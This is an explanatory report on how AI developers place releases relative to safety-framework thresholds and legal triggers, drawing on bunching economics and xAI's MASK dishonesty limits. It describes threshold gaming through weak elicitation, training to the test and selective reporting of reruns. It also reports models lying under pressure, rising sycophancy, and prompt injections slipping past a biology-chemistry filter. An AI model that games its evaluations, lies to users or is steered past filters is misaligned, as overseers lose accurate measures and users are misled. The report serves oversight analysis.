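# How AI developers place model releases relative to their own safety thresholds and to regulatory triggers

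## What thresholds does an AI release face, and where can it stand relative to them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level. Such a level, set by the company itself, is a voluntary threshold. Governments add regulatory triggers, which are conditions that bring a model or a company under a rule, such as training compute, revenue or a test result. A release's placement is where it stands relative to one of these thresholds or triggers, and it largely determines what extra work, cost or delay is required of the developer.

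### How companies came to publish thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own framework that December.

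The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty, but it obliged each signatory to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models came to them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of use, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached them.

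Four more companies signed later. METR, a research organisation, had proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The signatories that had not done so by then included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

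The core of a framework is an if-then promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal form in which safeguards must reach a stated level once risk reaches a matching one, and the company pauses if it cannot achieve this. Real frameworks are looser. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it did what it promised.

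### What the lines measure, and who checks them

The simplest threshold is set on an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once that number exceeds 10^25. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes compute as fairly easy to measure but an imperfect proxy, since more compute does not always bring more risk. Other thresholds are based on the developer's revenue, regardless of the model's abilities. California's SB 53, for instance, uses annual revenue to identify the "large" developers that must publish a framework.

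Most voluntary thresholds concern capability, meaning what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, so the threshold depends largely on how "meaningful" is interpreted. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, frameworks describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining the term, and the developer has to judge whether a model qualifies.

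Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. xAI (2025), the maker of Grok, set a propensity threshold in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. A model was acceptable for deployment if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI also set a threshold for safeguard performance, under which the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Neither number appears in the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026.

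A company could also state the tolerable risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a cap on how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so capability thresholds have become the usual compromise.

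| What the line measures | Who sets it | Who measures | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Lawmakers | The developer, from its training records | A regulator |
| Company revenue | Lawmakers | The company, from its accounts | A regulator |
| Capability | Mostly the developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer's leadership |
| Propensity | The developer | The developer; outsiders can repeat a published test | The developer's leadership |
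| Safeguard performance | The developer | The developer, often on private test questions | The developer's leadership |

The last three rows involve a conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists this among the difficulties of the approach, because companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, and so stay below a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

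A voluntary threshold can also acquire legal force without any lawmaker choosing its level. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to match the Californian and European requirements, while keeping its older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

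### One model in six places

Heron is an invented model whose developer has adopted the cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The developer tests Heron on a hundred hacking tasks and treats solving sixty as the sign that it may have reached the High threshold. An internal panel weighs the score with other evidence before management decides.

If Heron solves 20 tasks, it is well below the threshold. The developer must run the tests and report the results to the panel, which can then decide that nothing more is needed. Some companies require even less for weak models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) imposes no requirements on them and leaves them to the company's general AI governance programme.

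At 57, Heron is just below the High threshold. Its developer formally has the same duties as it did at 20, but three more solved tasks could trigger the full set of High duties. Companies have several ways to act before a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross, and its advisory group can call for deeper tests. Google has an alert threshold that a model reaches before the actual one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, according to the model card quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. A developer can also keep a safety margin, a set distance between the measured result and the threshold to allow for error, though this is difficult. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer in scale, but in an October 2024 review, published in its log of policy updates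 (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

Now suppose Heron scores 57, but its testers suspect that a skilled attacker with better tools could get it to complete ten more tasks. The developer cannot rule out High capability, so it classifies Heron as High as a precaution. It must then meet every requirement that would apply if Heron had clearly crossed the threshold. OpenAI applied this reasoning one level higher in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

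At 75 there is no doubt, and Heron can go on general sale only above the line with safeguards. The developer owes three things under the cybersecurity rules:

- security strong enough to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy;
- protection against misuse by customers, in place before the release;
- protection against harmful action by the model itself, before large-scale use inside the company.

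It must also write a report on how well these measures work, and the panel must find that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold.

If the filters against misuse are too weak for the general public, the developer may offer Heron only to vetted security firms and public agencies. Under OpenAI's rules, trust in the recipients can count as a safeguard. The developer must still secure the weights to the same standard, but its case that misuse is adequately controlled depends on who the customers are. xAI similarly reserves the option to limit a model's full functions to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. By mid-2026, developers were restricting releases in practice. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, in the context of systems that their makers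 judged too consequential to release without robust restriction.

Finally, the developer may choose internal deployment only, using Heron on its own code without releasing it to anyone. It then no longer has to guard against misuse by outside customers, but it must still meet the requirements for security and large-scale internal use. Which requirements apply depends largely on the danger in question. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI's guidelines list security controls and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse, but they have no entry for internal use. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before an external launch at the relevant capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extends that requirement to large internal deployments, but only for models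 with advanced abilities in AI research. At OpenAI's Critical level, withholding the model from customers is not enough, because the company has pledged to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These placements can overlap, since a company may classify a model as above a threshold out of caution and also restrict its release. Each placement applies to only one threshold. If Heron's training took more than 10^25 operations and the developer offers it in Europe, the presumption of systemic risk applies whether Heron solves 20 tasks or 75.

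### Four ways to change a placement

Suppose Heron first scores 62 and its developer wants a score below 60. The developer can alter the model, for example by removing hacking material from the training data or by releasing a smaller version. Often this is what a threshold should bring about, since a model that is actually less able to attack computers is less dangerous. The same is true of training a model to lie less. The change is less useful if the developer trains for the test and the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't change.

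The developer can change the measurement without changing Heron. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Giving the model fewer attempts per task or weaker supporting software will lower its score. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Weak elicitation can also be unintentional. In the same October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. Only seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared included a commitment on elicitation.

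A third option is to reinterpret the rule. The score stays at 62, but the panel decides that 60 was only a guide and that the evidence as a whole falls short of High. Or it decides that Heron is a minor update of a model it has already assessed, or that use by a few hundred engineers is not "large-scale". Frameworks leave room for such judgements, and many will be reasonable. Legal triggers leave some room too. A policy analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for a quick and reliable procedure for developers to contest the presumption that applies at 10^25 operations.

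The developer can also change the rule. It can raise the threshold, drop the category or invoke a competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. To change a regulatory trigger, a developer would have to lobby for a different law. Revision is not suspicious in itself, because people knew so little about these dangers in 2023, and some revisions add duties.

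Closeness to a threshold doesn't show intent either. Suppose each new model from Heron's developer solves five more tasks than the last. Exactly one must then score between 55 and 59, whatever anyone at the company wants. More frequent releases mean smaller steps, so more models will land near a threshold. Test scores are also noisy, and developers tend to write thresholds for dangers they expect to meet soon, which puts the thresholds near their next models from the start. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, mainly from whether the developer saw a 62 before it changed the model, the test, the reading or the rule, and what reason it gave at the time.

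## When does it pay to stay just below a threshold?

A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to pay for better security and new filters, and perhaps delay the release by months. Economists call such a threshold a notch because the cost jumps at one point instead of rising gradually. A developer near a notch has to work out whether a slightly better model would earn enough to cover the added cost.

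### The levels no developer should choose

Let x be a model's level on the scale the threshold uses, and suppose each unit of x earns the developer b dollars. Let T be the highest level free of extra duties. Above T, the developer pays a fixed cost K. A release is therefore worth bx up to T and bx − K above it.

A release exactly at T earns bT, and a release at a higher level x earns bx − K. The higher release earns more only if x exceeds T by more than K/b.

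For Heron, the invented model from the last section, the High duties begin at sixty solved tasks, so T is 59. Suppose that each extra task solved comes with another $10 million in revenue, because a model that is better at hacking is usually better at programming too, and that the High duties cost $80 million. Then K/b is 8 tasks.

| Tasks solved | Revenue ($ million) | Cost of duties ($ million) | Worth to the developer ($ million) |
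|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 550 | 0 | 550 |
| 59 | 590 | 0 | 590 |
| 60 | 600 | 80 | 520 |
| 62 | 620 | 80 | 540 |
| 67 | 670 | 80 | 590 |
| 75 | 750 | 80 | 670 |

With these numbers, no developer should release a model that solves 60 to 66 tasks, because it would be worth less than one that solves 59. A model that solves 67 would be worth the same as one that solves 59. A Heron that solves 62 is worth $50 million less than one that solves 59, so its developer would gain by weakening it to 59 if that cost less than $50 million.

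Kleven and Waseem (2012) derive the same range for taxpayers in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*. They call it "strictly dominated" because a person just above a tax notch could take home more by working and earning less. For a developer, the range is dominated whatever training costs, provided that better models cost at least as much to train.

Training costs affect which other developers stop at 59. A developer planning a model that would score 75 can aim for 59 instead and save part of the training cost. If each task above 59 brings in only $4 million after training costs, giving up sixteen of them loses $64 million and avoids $80 million in duties. Once the developer has trained the model, it can no longer save that money. The sixteen tasks are then worth the full $160 million, and the developer should cross the threshold.

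The range is also wider when customers value the dangerous skill less. If a developer could remove Heron's hacking ability but keep most of its programming ability, each hacking task might be worth only $2 million, and the range would widen to 40 tasks. Developers should therefore be quicker to hold back a skill that few customers pay for.

### Noise, reputation and rivals

Scores are noisy, so a developer cannot be sure of landing on 59. Suppose the official score differs from its target by a random error with a standard deviation of two tasks. Aiming for 59 then has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold and an expected cost of $40 million. Aiming for 57 gives up $20 million in revenue but cuts the chance of crossing to 16%, so the total expected cost falls to about $33 million. At 55, the total rises to $42 million. A safety margin of about two tasks is therefore best, and releases should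 cluster a little below the threshold.

Noisier test scores do not always justify a wider margin. With a standard deviation of five tasks, roughly the sampling error of a hundred-task test, each task of margin reduces revenue by more than it reduces the expected expense of the duties. The developer should then release its strongest model and accept the duties if the score triggers them. A margin chosen this way protects the developer from an unwanted expense, while Anthropic's first policy used a buffer to catch dangerous models early. An outsider who sees only the scores could not tell which purpose a margin serves.

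Declaring a crossing can also improve a developer's reputation, because customers may read it as proof of a powerful model and officials may read it as proof of a responsible company. If this reputation is worth R, the net cost of crossing is K − R. With R at $30 million, the range to avoid shrinks from 8 tasks to 5. With R at $100 million, crossing brings the developer $20 million on top of the extra revenue, and the prediction reverses, so there should be too few models just below the line and too many just above it. The developer can collect the $20 million without building a stronger model, by classifying a Heron at 57 as High out of caution.

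The gain from crossing a threshold is most likely to exceed the cost of the required safeguards at a company that built its filters and secured its weights for an earlier model, because it has already paid much of that cost.

A rival's release changes b, which can make a developer more or less likely to cross the threshold. If a competitor brings out a model that scores 70, customers may abandon anything much weaker, and each extra task could be worth $20 million. The range then narrows to 4 tasks. But if the competitor sells a similar model cheaply and prices fall, b might drop to $5 million and the range would widen to 16. A competitor clause affects K instead. If it lets the developer drop safeguards that make up half the total cost, K falls to $40 million and the range halves.

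The range disappears if duties rise gradually. Suppose the developer pays $4 million for each task above 59, so that the full $80 million falls due only at 79. A Heron at 62 then costs $12 million in duties and is worth $608 million, more than it would be at 59. Economists call the point where these duties begin a kink, because the slope of the cost changes there but its level does not jump. A developer would stop at a kink only if one more task brought in less than $4 million after training costs.

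### How economists look for bunching

When many people or firms face the same notch, more of them than expected end up just on the more favorable side and fewer just beyond it, a pattern known as bunching. Comparing the two groups would mislead, because their members chose which side to be on. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that the standard comparisons across a threshold are valid only when people cannot fully control where they land. When they can, researchers use bunching methods instead.

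In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) tested whether incomes reported on US tax returns bunch at kinks, the income levels where the marginal tax rate changes. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Saez also found some bunching at the point where income tax begins, but none at any other kink.

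Notches give stronger incentives. In Pakistan, crossing into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income, so tax bills jumped at each cut-off. Kleven and Waseem used the records of every personal income tax filer from 2006 to 2008. They grouped taxpayers into 100-rupee income bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from each notch. They used the curve to estimate how many people would have been in the bands near the notch if it hadn't existed. They then measured bunching as the surplus of taxpayers below the cut-off relative to this estimate, and the gap as the shortfall above it.

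The gap also shows how many people fail to respond, since nobody should be in the dominated range. About 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed who would have been in that range without the threshold stayed there. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people misreading or not knowing the tax rules. They estimate that without such frictions, bunching among wage earners would have been ten times as large.

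A missing pile-up is therefore weak evidence that a threshold has no effect.

### Fifty employees in France

When French firms reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. Large dismissals also cost them more. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect of these rules using tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers.

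Without special rules, the number of firms falls with size along a regular curve called a power law. The French data depart from this curve around the threshold, with more firms than expected from about 46 to 49 employees and fewer than expected from there to about 59. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% at 47.

From the shape of this break, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The jump in cost at the fiftieth worker was only about 21% of one worker's wage, and most of the burden came from costs that kept rising as firms grew. Consistent with the logic of K/b, going from 49 to 59 workers would add about €13,900 in regulatory costs, close to the €13,500 in extra profit that company accounts show between the two sizes. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if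 wages could fall freely.

That result depends on how one counts employees. The tax data contain the number each employer declares. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted staff from payroll records, which are harder for employers to manipulate. The spike at 49 vanished in the recount. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, and firms commonly left out just enough workers to declare 49. Firms faced no penalty for a false figure on the tax form. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but hardly rose at a true size of 50.

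In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen defend the earlier estimates, which Van Reenen helped to produce. They point out that the payroll data also have errors, since up to 18% of the hours are estimated and agency workers are missing although the law counts them. They also argue that the cost estimates depend on a shift in the whole distribution of firm sizes, which appears in several datasets, and not on the exact spike at 49 employees. This is a fair defence of the 2.3% figure, but it gives much less support to the idea that the firms at 49 had really stopped growing. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms which under-reported went on to grow about as fast as others.

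### Disclosure rules for US companies

In the United States, many disclosure and governance rules begin to apply when a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, passes a set amount. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching below three of these thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. From the amount of bunching, they inferred that each set of rules costs companies near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. They estimated the total for the median public company at 4.3%, or at least 2.3% assuming companies can easily avoid the thresholds.

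The US evidence has an advantage over the French because the rules started at known dates within the period studied. According to a summary from the Darden School of Business, there was no such bunching before the rules existed, so round numbers or some natural feature of company sizes are unlikely to explain the pattern. The companies kept down their float, which is what the rules measured, mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares. They did not cut investment, and their business stayed much the same.

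The rules affected whether private companies went public more than whether public ones left the market. A brief from the Cato Institute suggests that this is because companies cannot recover some of the up-front costs, so a company that has already paid them has less to gain by leaving. Similarly, a developer that has already built its safeguards has less to gain by keeping its next model below a threshold.

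### Why AI releases are harder to read

There are few AI releases to compare. In French manufacturing, 200,000 firms face one rule, while each AI developer has its own thresholds and tests and releases only a handful of important models a year. Suppose the scores of ten releases would naturally be spread evenly between 40 and 80 tasks. Each release has a one-in-five chance of landing in the 8-task range above the threshold, so all ten will miss it by luck about one time in nine. With twenty releases, that chance falls to about 1%, but few developers keep the same test and threshold for that long.

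Developers also control capability less precisely than employers control headcount. An employer with 49 workers can decline to hire one more, but a developer commits to a training run months before it knows what the model will be able to do. The threshold may therefore influence which models it trains at all, and counting releases near the threshold would not detect this effect. Aghion and colleagues found a similar effect in France, where the share of firms that innovate dropped sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Those that did innovate tended to "swing for the fence", pursuing advances large enough to take them well past it. If AI developers behave the same way, the signs would be projects they never began and large jumps in capability between models.

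Developers can control some quantities more easily than a model's capabilities. They can plan a training run to use slightly less computing power than the amount that triggers a legal requirement. They can also adjust after training how often a model lies or answers forbidden questions. Numerical limits on such behaviour, like those xAI set for itself, are therefore a more promising place than capability thresholds to look for bunching, where results cluster just below a limit.

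A release usually faces several thresholds, and the costs of meeting them overlap. If $50 million of Heron's $80 million would be spent on security that a biology threshold already requires, crossing the cybersecurity line adds only $30 million, and the range to avoid shrinks to 3 tasks. The overlap will differ between developers, which makes the pattern even harder to see. Garicano and colleagues note that Portugal has several size thresholds for firms and that its data show no clear pile-up of firms like the one in France.

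Finally, the developer usually reports its own results. The French dispute and Saez's self-employed taxpayers both suggest that bunching in self-reported numbers can come from the reporting. Payroll records could reveal French employers' misstatements. But Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, add that employers never had to declare the headcount that actually triggered the labour duties, and that workers and unions outside the works council could not get the information to calculate it. An AI developer has even more freedom over what it reports if outsiders never see its discarded results. Without falsifying anything, it can repeat a test and report only a low score. If Heron has an even chance of scoring 59 or less on any one run, three independent runs give an 87.5% chance of at least one score below the line.

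### What a convincing test would need

Bunching alone doesn't show how strongly developers respond to a threshold. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) proved that the amount of bunching gives no information about the size of people's response without assumptions about how they would otherwise be distributed. A large pile-up may mean that many people moved there or that many would have been there anyway. Economists assume that the distribution would otherwise follow a smooth curve, which is reasonable for millions of taxpayers but almost meaningless for ten AI models.

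Researchers would need another source for the comparison. They could follow the US study and look at the same measure before and after a threshold takes effect. For AI, this would require a test that developers were already running before anyone attached duties to it. If developers are deliberately staying below the threshold, scores should begin to cluster below it once the duties start, but not at other round numbers that carry no duties.

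Outsiders could also hold back a second set of tasks as difficult as the official ones. If the developer has really weakened Heron, the model should do about equally well on both. Scores of 59% on the official tasks and 67% on the hidden ones would suggest weak elicitation on the official test, or training aimed at that test. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with a hundred tasks in each set, but would be very unlikely to with a thousand.

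A dated record of every version the developer tested would be more informative than any distribution. But even if the record showed a score of 62, quick retraining and a release at 58, it would not prove that the developer wanted to avoid the duties, because a developer that takes the danger seriously would do the same. The size of K would help to distinguish the two motives, because a developer that is avoiding cost should retrain to get below the threshold more often when the duties are expensive, and less often when it already has the safeguards in place.

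### Gradual duties

If the jump in cost makes 59 so attractive, lawmakers and companies could spread the duties over a range. Pakistan in effect tried this in 2008, when a reform let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule, which had notches, and a new one in which tax rose gradually. Where a notch disappeared, the bunching below it and the gap above it disappeared too. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, none of it statistically significant.

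A framework can approximate a gradual rise in costs with several small steps. Four steps of $20 million, spaced five tasks apart, would add up to the same $80 million for Heron, but each would give the developer a reason to avoid only landing within 2 tasks above it. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's promise to start on safeguards before a model crosses a threshold already move some of the work earlier.

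The main objection is that gradual duties are harder to administer. A regulator enforcing a single threshold has to establish only whether a model is above it, but under gradual duties it must also measure how far above, and every point of error changes what the developer owes. Gradual duties also give every developer above the threshold some reason to understate its results, though a weaker one. A false score one task lower would save Heron's developer $4 million at any level, whereas under the notch it would save $80 million at 60 and nothing at 75. Finally, some safeguards can't be applied in part, since half-secured weights can still be stolen.

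The French experience partly supports this objection. Askenazy and colleagues blame the evasion largely on complex rules about a workforce that is hard to measure, and on poor monitoring. During the period they studied, the main duties applied only after a firm had exceeded 50 full-time equivalents for twelve months out of three years. A 2019 law delayed some duties further, including profit-sharing, until a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. This spares firms whose headcount rises only briefly, but a five-year wait would be of little use for AI models, which developers replace within months.

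Requirements that rise gradually make most sense for quantities that outsiders can check from records, such as revenue or training compute. Capability scores are too noisy for that and depend too much on the developer's own testing. For these scores, a few well-spaced steps, with outside testing near each one, would remove much of the incentive to stop just below a threshold, without requiring anyone to know exactly how dangerous a model is.

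## Has a developer released models just below its own numerical limit?

xAI comes closest. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, required rates below 1 in 2 for dishonesty on MASK and below 1 in 20 for answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries. Over the next three months xAI reported dishonesty rates of 0.43, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.49, which looks like the bunching that a notch should produce. It also reported rates of 0.63 and 0.719, and released those models too.

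### How MASK counts a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish lying from being wrong. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to convince someone. Each question concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. The testers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. If the replies to these questions are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second AI model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions.

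In its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of xAI's safety work, reproduced one of the questions. The model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no when asked the same thing neutrally, it has lied.

MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it flatly contradicts what the model believes. When a model dodges the question, refuses or shows no stable belief, MASK records no lie but keeps the question in the total. A model can therefore lower its dishonesty rate by evading more, without telling the truth more often. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%.

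### The reported rates

xAI publishes its results in model cards, the documents that accompany each release.

| Date on the card | Model | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 0.43 | Below |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 0.719 | Above |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 0.47 | Below |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 0.63 | Above |
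| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 0.49 | Below |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | MASK | 0.46 | Below |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 0.27 | Below |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.007 | No longer in force |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 0.019 | No longer in force |

Grok 4 went on sale in July 2025, before the limit existed, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework. xAI told the model to be honest in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and found that this sharply reduced lying. The 0.43 rate appears to have been measured with that instruction in place, and xAI did not publish the rate without it.

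Six days later, xAI released a model well over the limit. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) said that the model was meant for programming and that xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". Yet xAI had run the test because customers could use the model for general chat. The card did not mention the limit. AI Lab Watch called the release a violation, since the limit made no exception for a model's purpose. That reading is slightly too strict, because the framework also allowed that for some types of release the benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. xAI could have invoked this clause for a coding model, but it didn't, and it offered no comparison of benefits and risks.

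Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without reasoning first, and only the reasoning mode met the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user lowered the rates to 0.21 with reasoning and 0.54 without. xAI left the instruction out of the prompt it deployed and advised developers who needed a truthful model to add it themselves.

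xAI relied on training to make Grok 4.1 more honest. The company's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says this training lowered the model's rate of lying but gives no figure from before it. In both modes, the final rate was below xAI's limit but higher than Grok 4's.

xAI changed the scoring twice in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.27 on a "modified version" of MASK, which it does not describe, alongside Grok 4's earlier 0.43. It gives no score for the multi-agent mode, because MASK's system prompts interfere with the agents' own instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The figure for Grok 4.6 is a correction that xAI issued five days after first publishing its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

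The mammoth question is an example of why someone might want to exclude role-play, although Ren and colleagues say they had already avoided clear cases of it. But the cards don't include a rate for Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.20 under the new scoring, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 0.49 to under 0.01 is due to the models becoming more honest.

### Is 0.49 really below one half?

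If the 1,000 MASK questions are a sample of all similar questions, the standard error of Grok 4.1's score is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000), or about 0.016, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.52. A model that lied half the time would score 0.49 or less on about one in four such tests. We therefore can't conclude from this score that Grok 4.1's true rate is below 0.50.

A developer would need a score of about 0.47 or lower to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. Grok 4 meets that easily, and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning barely does. Telling 0.49 apart from 0.50 with the same confidence would take roughly 6,800 questions.

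Read literally, however, the limit applies to the rate "on MASK", a fixed list of questions, so 0.49 satisfies it. The framework did not require a safety margin.

Scoring errors could matter more than the sample size. Ren and colleagues compared the automated scoring with human labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. If errors in each direction cancel out, the overall rate barely changes. But if the automated scoring missed lies more often than it wrongly counted other answers as lies, by one question in a hundred, Grok 4.1's rate would be 0.50.

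A developer could also train on the questions, since the 1,000 that xAI used are public. Ren and colleagues keep another 500 private to detect this, but the Grok model cards don't report a score on those. Even with that score, sampling error would hide any gap smaller than about five percentage points.

### The limit on biology and chemistry

The second limit is harder to check because xAI's cards from the period do not report the quantity it applies to. The closest figures, in the Grok 4.1 card, are for the input filter, a separate model that blocks sensitive requests before Grok answers them. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When the requests contained a prompt injection, text written to trick the system, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones.

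The limit applies to the answer rate, the share of restricted queries that Grok answers. Grok can answer only the requests that get past the filter, and it may refuse some of those, so the answer rate cannot be higher than the filter's miss rate. For plain requests, the answer rate was therefore at most 3%, which meets the limit if xAI used the same set of queries. Under prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of biology requests, and Grok would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of those to bring the answer rate below the 5% limit.

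The card does not show whether it did. Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests in a separate refusal test, but those requests broke xAI's general safety policy. xAI trains Grok to refuse when the intent to break the law is clear, whereas a restricted biology question may look like ordinary laboratory work. xAI also admitted that its earlier cards had mistakenly reported this test on English prompts only.

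AI Lab Watch pointed out that the framework does not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit includes attempts to get around the safeguards. A company passes easily if it counts only plain requests, but might fail if it also counts those attempts.

The figures for Grok 4.5 are closer to what the limit specified, although the limit had been removed two weeks earlier. With all safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries, which implies answer rates of about 2% and 3%.

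### Did xAI aim for the limit?

The best evidence that a developer has done this comes from xAI's Grok 4.1. xAI trained the model against lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. It set no numerical limit on sycophancy, which rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without. The lying rate also rose, but stayed just below xAI's limit of 0.50. xAI could have produced this pattern by training for honesty only until the model passed, or by doing a fixed amount of honesty training and happening to land just below the limit. Scores from earlier versions of Grok 4.1 would help distinguish these explanations, but xAI has not published them.

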